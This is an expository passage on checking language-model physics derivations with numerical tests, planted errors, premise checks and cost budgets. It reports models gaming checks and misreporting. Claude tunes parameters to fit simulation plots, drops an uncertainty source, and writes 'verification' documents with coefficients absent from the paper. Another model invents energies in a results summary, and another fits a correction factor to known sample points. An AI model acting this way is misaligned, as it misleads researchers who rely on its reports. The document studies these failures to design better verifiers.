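An outside checker can still help a model improve its work if the model can't decide whether it has passed. Yu (2026) studied this in *DUALITYCERT* with claims of Seiberg duality, which state that two different quantum field theories behave identically at low energies. Physicists support such claims by calculating quantities that must be equal in both theories, such as the sum of the cubes of the particles' charges under a certain symmetry. Yu's verifier calculates such quantities exactly, using fractions without rounding. If a claim passes, the verifier has found no contradiction but has not proved the duality.

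Yu started with pairs of theories that passed and made one change to the second theory in each pair:

- deleting an interaction term (38 claims)
- reversing the sign of a term (13)
- changing the charges (52)
- changing the size of a symmetry group (42)

This produced 145 broken claims. A language model received both theories and had to return a complete corrected version of the second. Yu set the analysis plan before collecting the main data, which prevents choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards. Each method had three tries at every claim, or 435 tries per model. The percentages below are the shares of tries that ended with a claim the verifier accepted.

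| Method | DeepSeek-Chat | Qwen-Plus | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 8.3% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Up to five rounds, told only that the claim failed | 16.6% | 14.0% | 23.2% |
| Up to five rounds, told which checks failed | 14.7% | 22.8% | 26.0% |
| Up to five rounds, names of failed checks hidden | 14.7% | 16.3% | 26.7% |
| Up to eleven separate attempts | 41.8% | 17.0% | 54.0% |

In Yu's study, retrying after a message that said only that the attempt had failed helped all three models, by 7.1 to 11.5 percentage points, though part of this gain must come from having more attempts. Naming the failed checks added another 8.7 points for Qwen-Plus but had no detectable effect on the other two. The experiment by Elimelech and colleagues could not show whether the content of an error message matters.

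Yu also compared two ways of using eleven attempts. A model could start afresh each time, or it could make one attempt followed by up to five rounds with messages saying only that it had failed and up to five with messages naming the failed checks. Starting afresh was better by 10.3 points for DeepSeek-Chat and 9.0 for MiniMax-M2.5, but worse by 14.7 points for Qwen-Plus. The comparison isn't entirely even, because an unusable reply ended a series of rounds but didn't stop a model making separate attempts. Between 32 and 45 percent of the five-round series that named the failed checks ended this way, so the rule may account for some of the difference.

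The study describes these methods as ways to "exploit" the verifier, meaning to make good use of it. It doesn't measure cheating, but it includes precautions against some forms of it. If a model copied the first theory and submitted it as the second, every comparison would succeed because the theory would be compared with itself. The program therefore rejects exact copies. It also shows the model at most which checks failed, never the numbers. For 111 of the 145 claims, the final test is stricter than the one used during the repair. Yu did not run a version without these precautions, so the study can't show how much they matter.

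An imperfect checker is more likely to let an error through when the model can make repeated attempts. Suppose a numerical test accepts a wrong line 1 percent of the time. If a model submits eleven independent wrong versions, the chance that at least one passes is 10.5 percent. A version that passes after many failures should therefore be tested again with different sample points.

### Who should write the evaluator?

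The program that compares the two sides of a line should calculate both values itself. If it used the model's value of 1.08198 for the right side of line 4 at x = 1, it would pass a false line even though its comparison was correct. *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (2026) describes this weakness in programs that check designs for physical devices. Its central finding is that the checker must itself derive the quantity it certifies.

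The most direct evidence for using a separate evaluator in physics derivations comes from Pozsgay and Vona, who changed their procedure after seeing the failure. They did not count errors before and after the change.

A language model can write the evaluator, preferably in a new session given only the equations and their assumptions. Morgensztern and colleagues built separate verifiers that work similarly, but warn that such a reviewer can still overlook a defect, as the original model did. For example, a second session of the same model may misread an ambiguous convention the same way the first did.

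### Choosing sample points late

A model that knows the sample points can adjust a formula until it agrees at those points, as Claude Code did with its correction factor of 0.27 for galaxy clustering. To prevent this, a program should choose the points only after the text of the derivation is final. If the program records its random seed, anyone can reproduce the choice.

The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. *Building to the Test* (2026), a study of coding agents, concludes that if an agent can call its checker during development, a passing score does not mean it built what the user asked for. Derivations differ from software, and none of the physics projects described here measured how many false passes late sampling prevents. But late sampling takes almost no extra work, and the argument for it is strong.

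Even with late sampling, the model can test its lines numerically at points it chooses while it writes, which may help it catch slips early. The final check should use points the model has not seen.

### Keeping the raw output

In Pozsgay and Vona's case, the model's description of the results included energies it had invented. An automatically saved log would probably have exposed them, because a reader could have compared the description with what the script had printed. The model should not retype or summarize the log.

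The system by Morgensztern and colleagues records the code and output of every calculation, and Akhmerov published 192 recorded agent sessions along with his code. Readers can detect a false report from logs like these, but someone still has to look at them, and neither project measured how many errors readers found that way. A useful log entry for a line-by-line check is short and contains the line, the code for both sides, the sample point, the two values and the verdict. A program can then compare every verdict in the model's summary with the log.

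### Planting errors

A good way to test a check that a model wrote is to add a deliberate error to a line, as suggested earlier for mistranslated formulas.

*SWE Atlas* (2026) applies this idea to tests that coding agents write for software. It deliberately breaks a program and reruns the agent's tests. Even the best models often wrote thorough-looking tests that still passed on the broken code. On one task, the benchmark replaced the whole body of an email-processing function with an instruction to return 0. GPT-5.4's tests still passed because they called the function only on messages it had already processed, for which 0 was the correct result.

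For the oscillator, a suitable planted error changes 1−e^(−x) in line 3 to 1+e^(−x), which makes the right side of line 3 the same as that of the false line 4. The check should fail at x = 1. If it passes because it uses only x = 20, the planted error has revealed a poor choice of sample point. It makes sense to plant several errors, such as a wrong sign, a missing factor of 2 and a lost term, because catching one doesn't show that the check would catch the others.

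Yu's benchmark shows that a planted change does not always produce the expected failure. While making the broken claims, Yu discarded 52 candidates because the verifier didn't return the expected verdict. Yu doesn't explain why in each case. Some of the changes may have been harmless, and others may have been faults that the verifier can't detect. The remaining 145 claims all contain faults that it can detect, so the benchmark can't be used to estimate how many faults the verifier misses.

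### Reading what the code tests

A check can catch the original error and still accept a bad repair. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) gives an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Programs often hold output in memory before sending it on, and "flushing" makes them send it at once. The bug was that a flush command had no effect on the underlying output. The official test wrote some text, gave the flush command, wrote more text and then checked whether any flush had happened.

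The test failed on the original code and passed on the official repair, so it detected the known error. But Qwen3-Coder-30B left the flush command broken and made the program flush after every write. Its patch still passed because the writes before and after the command had triggered a flush. When Gao cleared the record after the first write and then gave only the flush command, the patch failed. The patch also caused a new error for outputs that can't be flushed. Another small open model, Devstral Small 2, repaired the command and passed both tests.

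The official test checked whether any flush had happened, not whether the command had caused one, so its result was misread even though nobody had tampered with the test or written it to suit the model's patch. Similarly, a script that reports a residual of zero for "line 4" may have tested line 5.

A person should confirm that the code for each test matches the line in the derivation. Printing the tested expressions as formulas helps with this. They should also look for values that the script copied from the model's answer, and for tests that compare an expression with a rearranged copy of itself.

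The evidence that this step is necessary comes mainly from Akhmerov, who found most of his agents' errors by following the derivations himself. He used models from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.1, as well as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Errors became rarer with each generation, and by the end the results were mostly reliable once he had formulated the task correctly. But the models still couldn't reliably judge whether they had solved a task, especially the hardest ones. A rough automatic classification suggests that about a fifth of his roughly 2,900 prompts corrected agent errors.

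## Which wrong derivations pass at every line?

If each line of a derivation agrees numerically with the one before it, the last expression equals the first at the values tested. Comparing lines with each other can't show whether the first expression is the quantity that someone asked for.

Suppose the model had started the oscillator derivation from energy levels nħω instead of ħω(n+½), and then made no further mistakes:

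- Line 1: u = Σn e^(−nx) / Σe^(−nx)
- Line 2: u = −d/dx ln[1/(1−e^(−x))]
- Line 3: u = e^(−x)/(1−e^(−x))
- Line 4: u = 1/(e^x−1)

At x = 1, all four right sides equal 0.58198, but the correct mean energy is 1.08198. The derivation omits the ½ħω that the oscillator has even at absolute zero. The right sides agree at every other positive x too, and every step is valid, so more sample points, more digits, or a symbolic proof of each step would not reveal the error.

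The wrong result also passes some checks that don't depend on the derivation's steps. It is ½ lower than the correct result at every x, so both have the same slope and give the same heat capacity. In the classical limit, xu still approaches 1 (it is 0.995 at x = 0.01). The error is obvious only at low temperatures, where u falls to 0 instead of ½. If energies are measured from the ground state, nħω is the right premise, so whether this derivation is wrong depends on where the question sets zero energy.

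### Six faults that leave the lines in agreement

In each of these examples, all the algebra after the first line can be correct.

| Fault | Example | Derivation gives | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong premise | The oscillator's levels start at zero | u = 0.582 at x = 1 | 1.082 |
| Misread problem | The oscillator can move in three directions, but the model treats only one | u = 1.082 at x = 1 | 3.246 |
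| Formula from another system | A solid ball rolls down a slope of angle θ, but the model uses a cylinder's moment of inertia | Acceleration 0.667 g sin θ | 0.714 g sin θ |
| Term missing from a definition | The model defines the enthalpy of a monatomic ideal gas as U instead of U + pV | Heat capacity at constant pressure 1.5 Nk | 2.5 Nk |
| Convention changed throughout | A gas does 100 J of work, which the question counts as positive and the model as negative | −100 J | +100 J |
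| Result valid only in another regime | A 1-metre pendulum swings 90° to each side, but the model uses the equation for small swings | Period 2.01 s | 2.37 s |

The last two faults are easier to catch if they happen partway through the derivation. A program can test sin θ ≈ θ at 90° if the model writes it as a step, but not if the derivation starts from the small-swing equation. A sign convention that changes halfway makes two lines disagree, but one that differs from the question's convention throughout does not.

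### Wrong plans carried out correctly

Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, measured how often wrong solutions contain only true equations. Hegde tested LLaMA-2-7B-chat, an old and weak model, on school-level word problems, and it solved 27.8 percent of them. A computer algebra system checked every equation the model wrote and found no false equations in 67.1 percent of the wrong solutions.

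In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are true, but the correct answer is $18.

Hegde also trained a detector on other clues in the text, such as whether the solution used the numbers in the question and computed the quantity the question asked for. The detector flagged only 12 percent of solutions with a wrong plan, compared with 18.3 percent of correct solutions. Hegde's explanation is that the mistake lies in the choice of arithmetic and can't be detected from the arithmetic itself, so finding it requires other evidence.

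The 67.1 percent figure probably doesn't apply to current models or to physics, since the equivalent share varied widely even among the three small models that Elimelech and colleagues tested.

### Schwartz's collider calculation

In the last two weeks of December 2025, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation, using only written instructions. He published his account in March 2026.

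The calculation concerned the C-parameter, which measures the shape of the spray of particles from an electron-positron collision. It is 0 when the particles form two narrow, opposite jets, and 1 when they fly out evenly in all directions. Three particles can reach at most ¾, when they have equal energies and fly apart at 120°. Higher values require a fourth particle, and just above ¾ the standard approximation predicts an infinite spike. The aim was to replace the spike with a correct, smooth curve.

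The central equation, called a factorization formula, combines three parts to give the prediction: the collision that produces the three jets, the internal structure of each jet (described by a jet function), and the low-energy radiation between them. Schwartz found that this formula was wrong in Claude's draft because Claude had copied something from a different physical system without adapting it. Every later step followed from the formula. It looked natural, and even Schwartz didn't notice the error right away and took hours to confirm it. Claude could then repair the derivation after a short instruction to derive a new jet function.

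The finished paper, Schwartz's *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory* (2026), explains why a new function was necessary. The standard jet function measures only a jet's total mass, but the C-parameter also depends on direction. When a particle in a jet splits in two, the split pushes C above ¾ only to the extent that the two fragments leave the plane of the three jets. A derivation that used the standard function could therefore contain no algebraic errors and still describe the wrong measurement.

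Claude had also compared its theory with EVENT2, a program that simulates these collisions, and the plots matched well. When Schwartz read the draft closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the errors. Agreement with a simulation is good evidence only if nobody has tuned the theory to produce it. For another plot, Schwartz had asked for an uncertainty band that combined three sources of uncertainty. Claude dropped one because it made the band too wide, then adjusted the curve to look smoother.

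When Schwartz asked Claude to verify that its formulas reduced to the known lower-order result, Claude wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that did not appear in the paper. The equations in such a document can all be consistent with each other, so a line-by-line check could pass it. Comparing its coefficients with the paper's would reveal the problem.

### What the standard cross-checks could catch

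Claude did not know which checks to run, so Schwartz had to name the field's standard ones. Each took Claude about five minutes and exposed bugs in the equations or the code.

One of these checks is renormalization group invariance. The three parts of the factorization formula each depend on an arbitrary energy scale, μ, which cannot affect the physical result. In the published paper, this requires three numbers, one for each part, to satisfy

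hard = jets + soft

where "hard" refers to the collision and "soft" to the low-energy radiation. At the lowest order, the numbers are a − 12.45 for the hard part, a − 24.90 for the jets and 12.45 for the soft part, where a is the same constant in both places. The equation therefore holds. The 12.45 comes from a term containing ln 3, which reflects the 120° angles between the jets.

Another check compares the prediction with a fixed-order calculation, which includes only the first few terms of the expansion. The paper subtracts its predicted logarithms from the EVENT2 results. If the coefficients are right, the remainder just above C = ¾ levels off instead of growing. One of those coefficients depends on the jet number plus twice the soft number, which is a − 24.90 + 24.90 = a.

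These two checks catch different mistakes. Suppose a model left the ln 3 terms out of both the jet and soft parts. The jet number would be a and the soft number 0, so the coefficient would still be a, and the comparison with EVENT2 would pass. But the first check would fail, because a − 12.45 does not equal a. Both checks can also miss an error in a constant term, because the theory can't predict the value at which the remainder levels off and the paper takes that value from the simulation.

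A line-by-line check would still have been useful. In the version of the paper dated 7 January 2026, the expansion of an intermediate function R contains an extra factor of 2. Apart from a common factor, substituting R into the formula for the distribution gives a term of 11.33 ln²c, where c is the rescaled distance above ¾, but the paper's next line has 5.67 ln²c. The second value is correct and agrees with the simulation, so checking only the final result would not reveal the inconsistency.

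Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check Claude's detailed calculations. The models caught some of each other's errors, but he found a few places where all three had missed terms. For instance, none of them correctly applied a standard convention for removing infinities, which left a stray log(4π). When models tend to make the same errors, their agreement is weaker evidence that a calculation is correct.

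### Checking premises outside the derivation

The remedy is to compare the first line, and every formula the derivation imports, with a calculation that does not use the derivation. For the oscillator, a program can compute the energy levels directly from the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, given only the particle's mass and the spring's potential energy.

The program replaces the continuous position with a grid of points, which turns the equation into a matrix whose eigenvalues are the energies. With 161 points between −8 and 8, in units of √(ħ/mω), the three lowest energies are 0.500, 1.498 and 2.496 in units of ħω. The deviations from ½, 3/2 and 5/2 come from the grid spacing, and halving the spacing reduces them to about a quarter. These values rule out levels at 0, 1 and 2.

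Published formulas need the same treatment, because they can contain misprints. The C-parameter paper takes its exact formula for the distribution below ¾ from earlier work and corrects a term that was printed there too small by a factor of √(C/6). At C = ¾, the corrected formula gives 7.64, which matches a separate calculation of the integral there. The misprinted formula gives 9.70, so a model that copied it could do every later step correctly and still be 27 percent too high.

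Sometimes the definition of a quantity is enough to test a claim that was never derived. One of Claude's drafts asserted, without a derivation, that low-energy radiation raises C in proportion to its energy. A quick test starts with three particles at 120° and adds a fourth with 1 percent of the total energy. C rises from 0.750 to about 0.765 if the fourth particle flies out at right angles to the plane of the other three, but barely changes if it stays in the plane. The assertion is incomplete because the effect also depends on direction.

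A small case that a program can solve exactly also works, as exact diagonalization did for the spin chains Pozsgay and Vona studied. The case must be large enough to include the behaviour being tested. A test with only one or two particles could have missed ChatGPT's unjustified extension of two-particle equations to more particles.

An outside calculation also makes assumptions. The grid calculation, for example, assumes a perfect spring, but a real molecule's bond weakens as it stretches, which brings the higher levels closer together. The grid calculation would confirm the levels ħω(n+½) for that spring without showing that they describe the molecule.

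A misread problem is the hardest fault to catch with a numerical check. If someone sets up the simulation from the model's description of the problem, the simulation and the derivation can agree even though both solve the wrong problem. It is safer to write the simulation from the original problem, ideally before reading the derivation.

### When an outside calculation costs too much

Even if the whole problem would take too long to simulate, it may be possible to test its premises separately. The test with four particles takes a fraction of a second, while simulating the full distribution takes many hours. It makes sense to start with the premises that support the largest number of later results.

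The next option is to test properties that any correct answer must have, such as a known limit, a symmetry, a conserved quantity or independence from an arbitrary scale. These tests take little work, but each detects only errors that violate the property it tests. A derivation that starts from nħω passes the classical-limit test but fails at absolute zero, so it is worth testing several properties that are as different as possible.

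An expert may also have a separate method for checking the result. In 2026, Claude calculated a scattering amplitude, which determines how likely particles are to interact in a particular way, to an accuracy known as nine loops. The theory was a simplified relative of the ones that describe real particles, but the calculation was still extremely complex. According to the blog post *Some HEP-TH News*, the physicist Lance Dixon had his own techniques for validating the result, but few problems have an expert available who can do this.

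Hegde tried a test that doesn't require knowing the right answer. A program changes one number in the question, repeats the steps of the model's original solution with the new number, and compares the result with the model's answer to the changed question. In the egg problem, raising the price from $2 to $5 gives 5 × 41 = 205 by the original steps, but the model answered 450. The mismatch suggested an error, though the test did not use the right answer, 45.

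Across 847 solutions, a match raised the chance that a solution was correct from 31.6 to 60.6 percent. A mismatch was much weaker evidence of an error, because it also occurred for 45.5 percent of the correct solutions. The test also fails if the model repeats its mistake. For example, a model that wrongly starts an oscillator's energy levels at zero will probably do so at every temperature, so the two answers will match. Hegde warns that the test may be less useful for models whose errors are more systematic.

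Otherwise, someone who knows the subject has to review the premises. It helps to have the model first list every starting formula, definition and convention, with its source and the conditions under which it holds. The list is usually much shorter than the derivation, but it may be incomplete, so the reviewer should also look for missing assumptions.

The reviewer's expertise matters a great deal here. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), Schwartz says he went on to use Claude with specialists in many other fields. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Great At Science But Not At Being A Scientist* reports that he can judge Claude's claims in his own field but tends to simply agree with it in unfamiliar ones.

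If a premise is untested, the result should be stated as conditional on it. For example, "If the levels are nħω, the mean energy is ħω/(e^x−1)" is true, and the four agreeing lines are good evidence for it.

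## What does it cost to automate the checks for a long derivation?

Checking a derivation takes three kinds of work: translating its lines into code, evaluating them, and investigating the ones that fail. The total cost is roughly

lines × (translation + sample points × evaluation time) + failed lines × investigation time

Evaluation needs only a computer, but translation and investigation often need a person as well. An hour of a physicist's time costs far more than an hour of processor time.

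### A budget for 200 lines

The checker built by Elimelech and colleagues used up to about 25 milliseconds of processor time per equation. At that speed, evaluating 200 lines takes at most about 5 seconds. If 50 of the lines contain integrals and each of those lines takes ten minutes per sample point, evaluation takes 8 hours and 20 minutes with one sample point and 25 hours with three.

At the false-alarm rate of 7.6 percent from the control test on the DLMF, about 15 true lines would fail. Suppose each takes ten minutes to investigate. Suppose also that a person needs two minutes to write the code for a line, or 20 seconds to review code that a model has written. The budget then looks like this:

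| Situation | Translation | Evaluation | False alarms | Largest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short formulas, model writes the code | 1.1 hours | 5 seconds | 2.5 hours | Investigation |
| The same, with 50 slow integrals | 1.1 hours | 8.3 hours | 2.5 hours | Evaluation |
| Short formulas, person writes the code | 6.7 hours | 5 seconds | 2.5 hours | Translation |
| Model writes the code, undefined results don't count as failures | 1.1 hours | 5 seconds | 0.4 hours | Translation |

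These inputs come from different settings, so the totals are only a guide. The 25-millisecond figure comes from university-level problems solved by small models, and the 7.6 percent figure comes from reference formulas that Mathematica had already confirmed. The times for a person's work are assumptions.

The number of false alarms is especially uncertain. In the main DLMF test, 69 percent of the formulas with a pass or fail result failed. At that rate, about 140 of 200 lines would fail, and investigating them one at a time would take 23 hours. But many failures can have the same cause. If the program is missing the assumption that x is positive, dozens of lines may fail at negative x, and adding that assumption fixes them all. It is therefore worth grouping the failed lines by the sample points at which they fail before examining any of them closely.

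### From typeset equations to code

Unless the evaluations are slow, translation is the likely bottleneck. It takes time itself, and its mistakes add to the number of failed lines.

The cheapest translators to run use fixed rules. Roggeveen and colleagues remove formatting commands from the LaTeX and then apply replacements, such as turning sin² x into (sin(x))². This costs almost nothing per line, but it works only for notation that someone has written a rule for. Greiner-Petter and colleagues started with a program that could translate 31.6 percent of the DLMF's formulas into Maple. After they added rules for more functions and for sums, integrals and derivatives, it translated about 62 percent into Maple and 71 percent into Mathematica. At 71 percent coverage, 58 lines of a 200-line derivation would remain untested.

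Most of the remaining failures involved functions for which the program had no rule, but another 418 had other causes. In 130 of these, the program could not work out the details of an operator such as a sum, including where the expression it applies to ends. For example, if n runs from 1 to 3, "Σ n + 2" is 8 when the 2 is outside the sum and 12 when it is inside. In 86 others, a prime mark did not stand for a derivative. Language models' LaTeX is likely to be harder to translate, because the DLMF uses special commands that identify each function. In ordinary LaTeX, u(x+1) could mean the function u evaluated at x+1 or u multiplied by x+1.

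A language model can handle a wider range of notation. Raz, Shalyt and colleagues (2025), in *From Euler to AI*, searched 455,050 papers for formulas that calculate π and had GPT-4o turn them into SymPy code. Mistakes in the code were common, so the program sent any error message back to the model, up to three times. This fixes code that crashes. To catch code that runs but calculates the wrong thing, the researchers looked for a simple relation between its result and π. Of 660 candidates, 385 passed. Some of the other 275 may have failed because they were never formulas for π, so the share of bad translations is unknown.

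GPT-4o also sometimes misread the value that a formula was supposed to equal. Raz and colleagues avoided the problem by ignoring the stated value and working out the correct one from the numerical result. A derivation checker can't do that, because it has to test the stated value.

When a line passes, that is usually evidence that the formula was translated correctly too, since a mistranslated formula rarely gives the right number by chance. A failure is harder to interpret because something as small as a difference in font can cause it. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a SymPy comparison that rejected −4in when the reference was −4ni with an upright i.

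Some symbols stand for operators, whose order matters, rather than numbers. *CMT-Benchmark* (2025), a set of problems in condensed matter theory, needed a parser that could handle them. If x and p are numbers, xp − px is always zero, but for the position and momentum operators of quantum mechanics it is iħ. A numerical test can use matrices instead, but if they include only a harmonic oscillator's lowest N levels, the last diagonal entry of xp − px is wrong. The test has to ignore that entry to avoid rejecting a correct line.

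### Finding the assumptions

A program also needs the meaning of each symbol and the values that symbol can take. As the DLMF test showed, some of this information may appear only in the surrounding text.

Sibuet, Saggion and Rossi (2026), in *MioFFAn*, tested whether a small language model, Qwen3-4B, could recover this information from six engineering papers. When first identifying the symbols in an equation, the model found 57.7 percent of the characters that experts had marked. Given the experts' list of symbols, it scored 97 percent on a standard measure of recognising which symbols had the same meaning. But the passages it chose as the source of each meaning overlapped with the experts' choices by only 15 percent. It often found the right part of the paper but marked a whole paragraph instead of a sentence. A larger model would probably do better, and six papers are a very small sample.

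Asking the model for its assumptions is easier than searching the derivation for them. CMT-Benchmark requires contributors to list every parameter, variable and function in a solution and define them all in the question, and it does not allow the model to introduce new variables in its answer. Someone checking a derivation can similarly ask the model for a table of each symbol's meaning and allowed values. Reviewing 20 symbols at a minute each takes 20 minutes, about as long as investigating two failed lines.

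### The cost in tokens

Elimelech and colleagues used text patterns to find equations. This requires no tokens, so the only extra tokens are those the model writes when it responds to an interruption.

Patterns don't work when the claim is buried in prose. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) uses the model itself to extract the claims. At regular intervals, the system starts a second copy of the model from the text so far and asks it for the facts that a checking program needs, such as the moves made in a maze. The original keeps writing in the meantime. If the program finds a mistake, the system deletes what the model has written since that point and adds feedback.

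The total number of tokens, including those for verification, varied widely. Compared with the same model working without checks, Qwen3-30B used:

- 62 percent as many on Game of 24, where the aim is to make 24 from given numbers
- 106 percent as many on logic puzzles
- 133 percent as many on mazes, with up to two attempts
- 174 percent as many on writing code, with up to two attempts

Checking can save tokens because early feedback may stop the model from pursuing a useless approach. Accuracy also rose on all four tasks, including from about 89 to 98 percent on the mazes. Extraction rarely failed on the mazes, with 5 wrong results and 15 missing ones among about 12,000. But a position in a maze is much simpler than an equation with integrals and unstated assumptions, and none of the tasks involved a physics derivation.

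Having a model write a new script for every check uses more tokens. The verifier that Gao and colleagues tested on physics problems needed about 68 scripts per solution over ten rounds of grading. The same procedure would need 1,660 scripts for a 200-step derivation. Saving the code from the first pass avoids most of this token use, because an ordinary program can then run it at any number of sample points without the model.

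Rereading the derivation can cost more than writing the checks. Suppose the derivation has 200 lines and averages 100 tokens per line, including the prose. If a model translates each line into a check in a separate call and rereads everything up to that line, it reads about 2 million tokens. Translating 20 lines per call reduces this to 110,000.

### Slow evaluations

A time limit, such as the 30 seconds in the DLMF test, is a quick way to find the slow lines. For the 50 slow integrals in the budget, it would cut the evaluation time from over eight hours to 25 minutes, but all 50 lines would remain untested.

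The time and memory needed for some calculations rise steeply with their size. Finding all the energies of a spin chain by exact diagonalization takes roughly eight times as long for each added spin, because each spin doubles the number of rows in the matrix and the time grows with the cube of that number. If a chain of 12 spins takes ten seconds, one of 16 takes more than 11 hours, and the matrix grows from 0.13 to 34 gigabytes in double precision.

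Loop integrals in quantum field theory have four variables per loop before any simplification. On a grid with 20 points per variable, one loop needs 160,000 evaluations of the integrand, and two loops need 25.6 billion. At a microsecond per evaluation, one loop takes 0.16 seconds, two take seven hours, and three would take 130 years. Random sampling avoids this growth because its error does not depend directly on the number of variables.

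Checking a step often doesn't require evaluating the integral. If the step only rearranges the integrand, comparing the two integrands at a few points takes milliseconds. This works only if the variables and limits stay the same.

When the integrals do have to be evaluated, there are several ways to reduce the time. Suppose the 50 slow lines form a single chain of equal expressions with one false step:

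| Method | Evaluations | Time on one processor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate every line | 50 | 8.3 hours | Slow |
| Compare the ends of five sections, then check every line in the faulty one | up to 15 | 2.5 hours | Misses errors that cancel within a section |
| Bisection | about 8 | 1.3 hours | Finds only one false step |
| Reuse values, if there are only five different integrals | 5 | 50 minutes | A careless match can hide an error |
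| Start with low precision | 50 short ones | 5 minutes | Misses small errors |

The last row assumes that the program uses random sampling and that ten minutes gives an error of 0.1 percent. Reaching an error of 1 percent then takes a hundredth of the time, or six seconds. This is accurate enough to catch a lost factor of 2 and most wrong signs, so it makes sense to run the six-second check first. The program can then run more precise evaluations on the lines that passed.

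Reusing computed values saves the most computation when the same integral appears in many lines while the terms around it change. The program should reuse a value only if the integrand, limits and sample point are all identical. Otherwise, if the model changed a limit by mistake, the line would still pass. If the derivation may contain several errors, comparing the first and last lines of each section works better than bisection, because each faulty section shows up separately.

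A full sweep takes ten minutes on 50 processors. It uses the same total processor time, but may still be cheaper than having someone plan a cleverer search.

### Writing derivations for easier checking

Elimelech and colleagues point out that chip designers add structures to a circuit just to make it easier to test. They suggest training language models to write in a similar way, with explicit intermediate claims that a program can check. Nobody has yet measured how much this would help with long derivations, but some of it needs only a change to the instructions:

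- **Write out the intermediate equations.** "After some algebra" hides the steps where a sign is most likely to disappear. Doubling the number of lines from 200 to 400 adds only 5 seconds of evaluation if the formulas are short, although it also doubles the translation.
- **State the allowed values.** "For x > 0" beside the equation is easier for a program to find than the same condition three paragraphs earlier.
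- **Give each symbol one meaning.** If n is the energy level in one line and the number of particles per unit volume in another, a program may use the same number for both.
- **Label definitions.** The program can then store them instead of trying to test them.

Alternatively, the model can write each equation as code, and a program can typeset it. Turning code into a formula is much easier than turning a formula into code, because the code already specifies every bracket and operation. This removes most of the translation work, and the reader sees the same equation that the numerical check tests. Akhmerov printed his paper's equations from Lean this way.

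Specialized libraries can also make translation easier. *fieldsmith* (Mirkov, 2026) presents one for classical field theory, such as electromagnetism. The user declares the fields and parameters, then types equations in LaTeX. The library writes out every component and tests the equation symbolically, so it can check some of the tensor formulas that general-purpose checkers handle poorly.

This is possible partly because the library has fixed rules for parsing notation. It always parses ∂φ² as the derivative of φ², so anyone who means the square of the derivative has to add brackets. If φ = x², the two readings give 32 and 16 at x = 2, but both give 4 at x = 1.

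Speed is rarely a problem for small cases. Mirkov reports that checking a symmetry of one theory with 180 terms took about six seconds. At that rate, 200 checks would take about 20 minutes. All 18 worked examples took 310 seconds on one processor core. For solutions that are too complicated to simplify, the library can also calculate residuals at random points. In the magnetic monopole example, the residual was about 10⁻¹⁶⁴ when one of the fields had the correct sign and 0.45 when it had the wrong sign.

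The library does not accept sums or integrals written in LaTeX, so it could not read line 1 of the oscillator derivation. It also handles only classical fields and becomes impractical for theories with larger symmetry groups. A specialised library takes a lot of work to build and can contain mistakes of its own. An earlier version of two examples had a symmetry test that could never fail. But fixing such a mistake benefits every later derivation.

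### Compared with a formal proof or an expert

Krippendorf and colleagues say a one-line step can take a day to formalize in Lean. At that rate, a 200-line derivation would take 200 working days, although AI agents can be much faster, as they were in Akhmerov's project. The extra effort can be worth it for a result that many people will rely on. Running the numerical check first is still sensible, because it takes little time and prevents wasted attempts to prove a false line.

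Experts in *Hard2Verify* took about 16 minutes per step of an olympiad solution. At that rate, an expert would need roughly 50 hours to read 200 lines. A line of algebra should usually take less time, because olympiad steps are often whole arguments. An expert can also review the premises in the same reading.

Numerical checks and expert reading are most useful together, and the time they take then depends heavily on the share of lines the program can test. If it can test 71 percent, an expert has to read the other 58 lines, which takes almost 16 hours at the same rate. At 90 percent, the expert reads 20 lines in about 5 hours. In the first row of the budget, translation and false alarms add another 3.6 hours.
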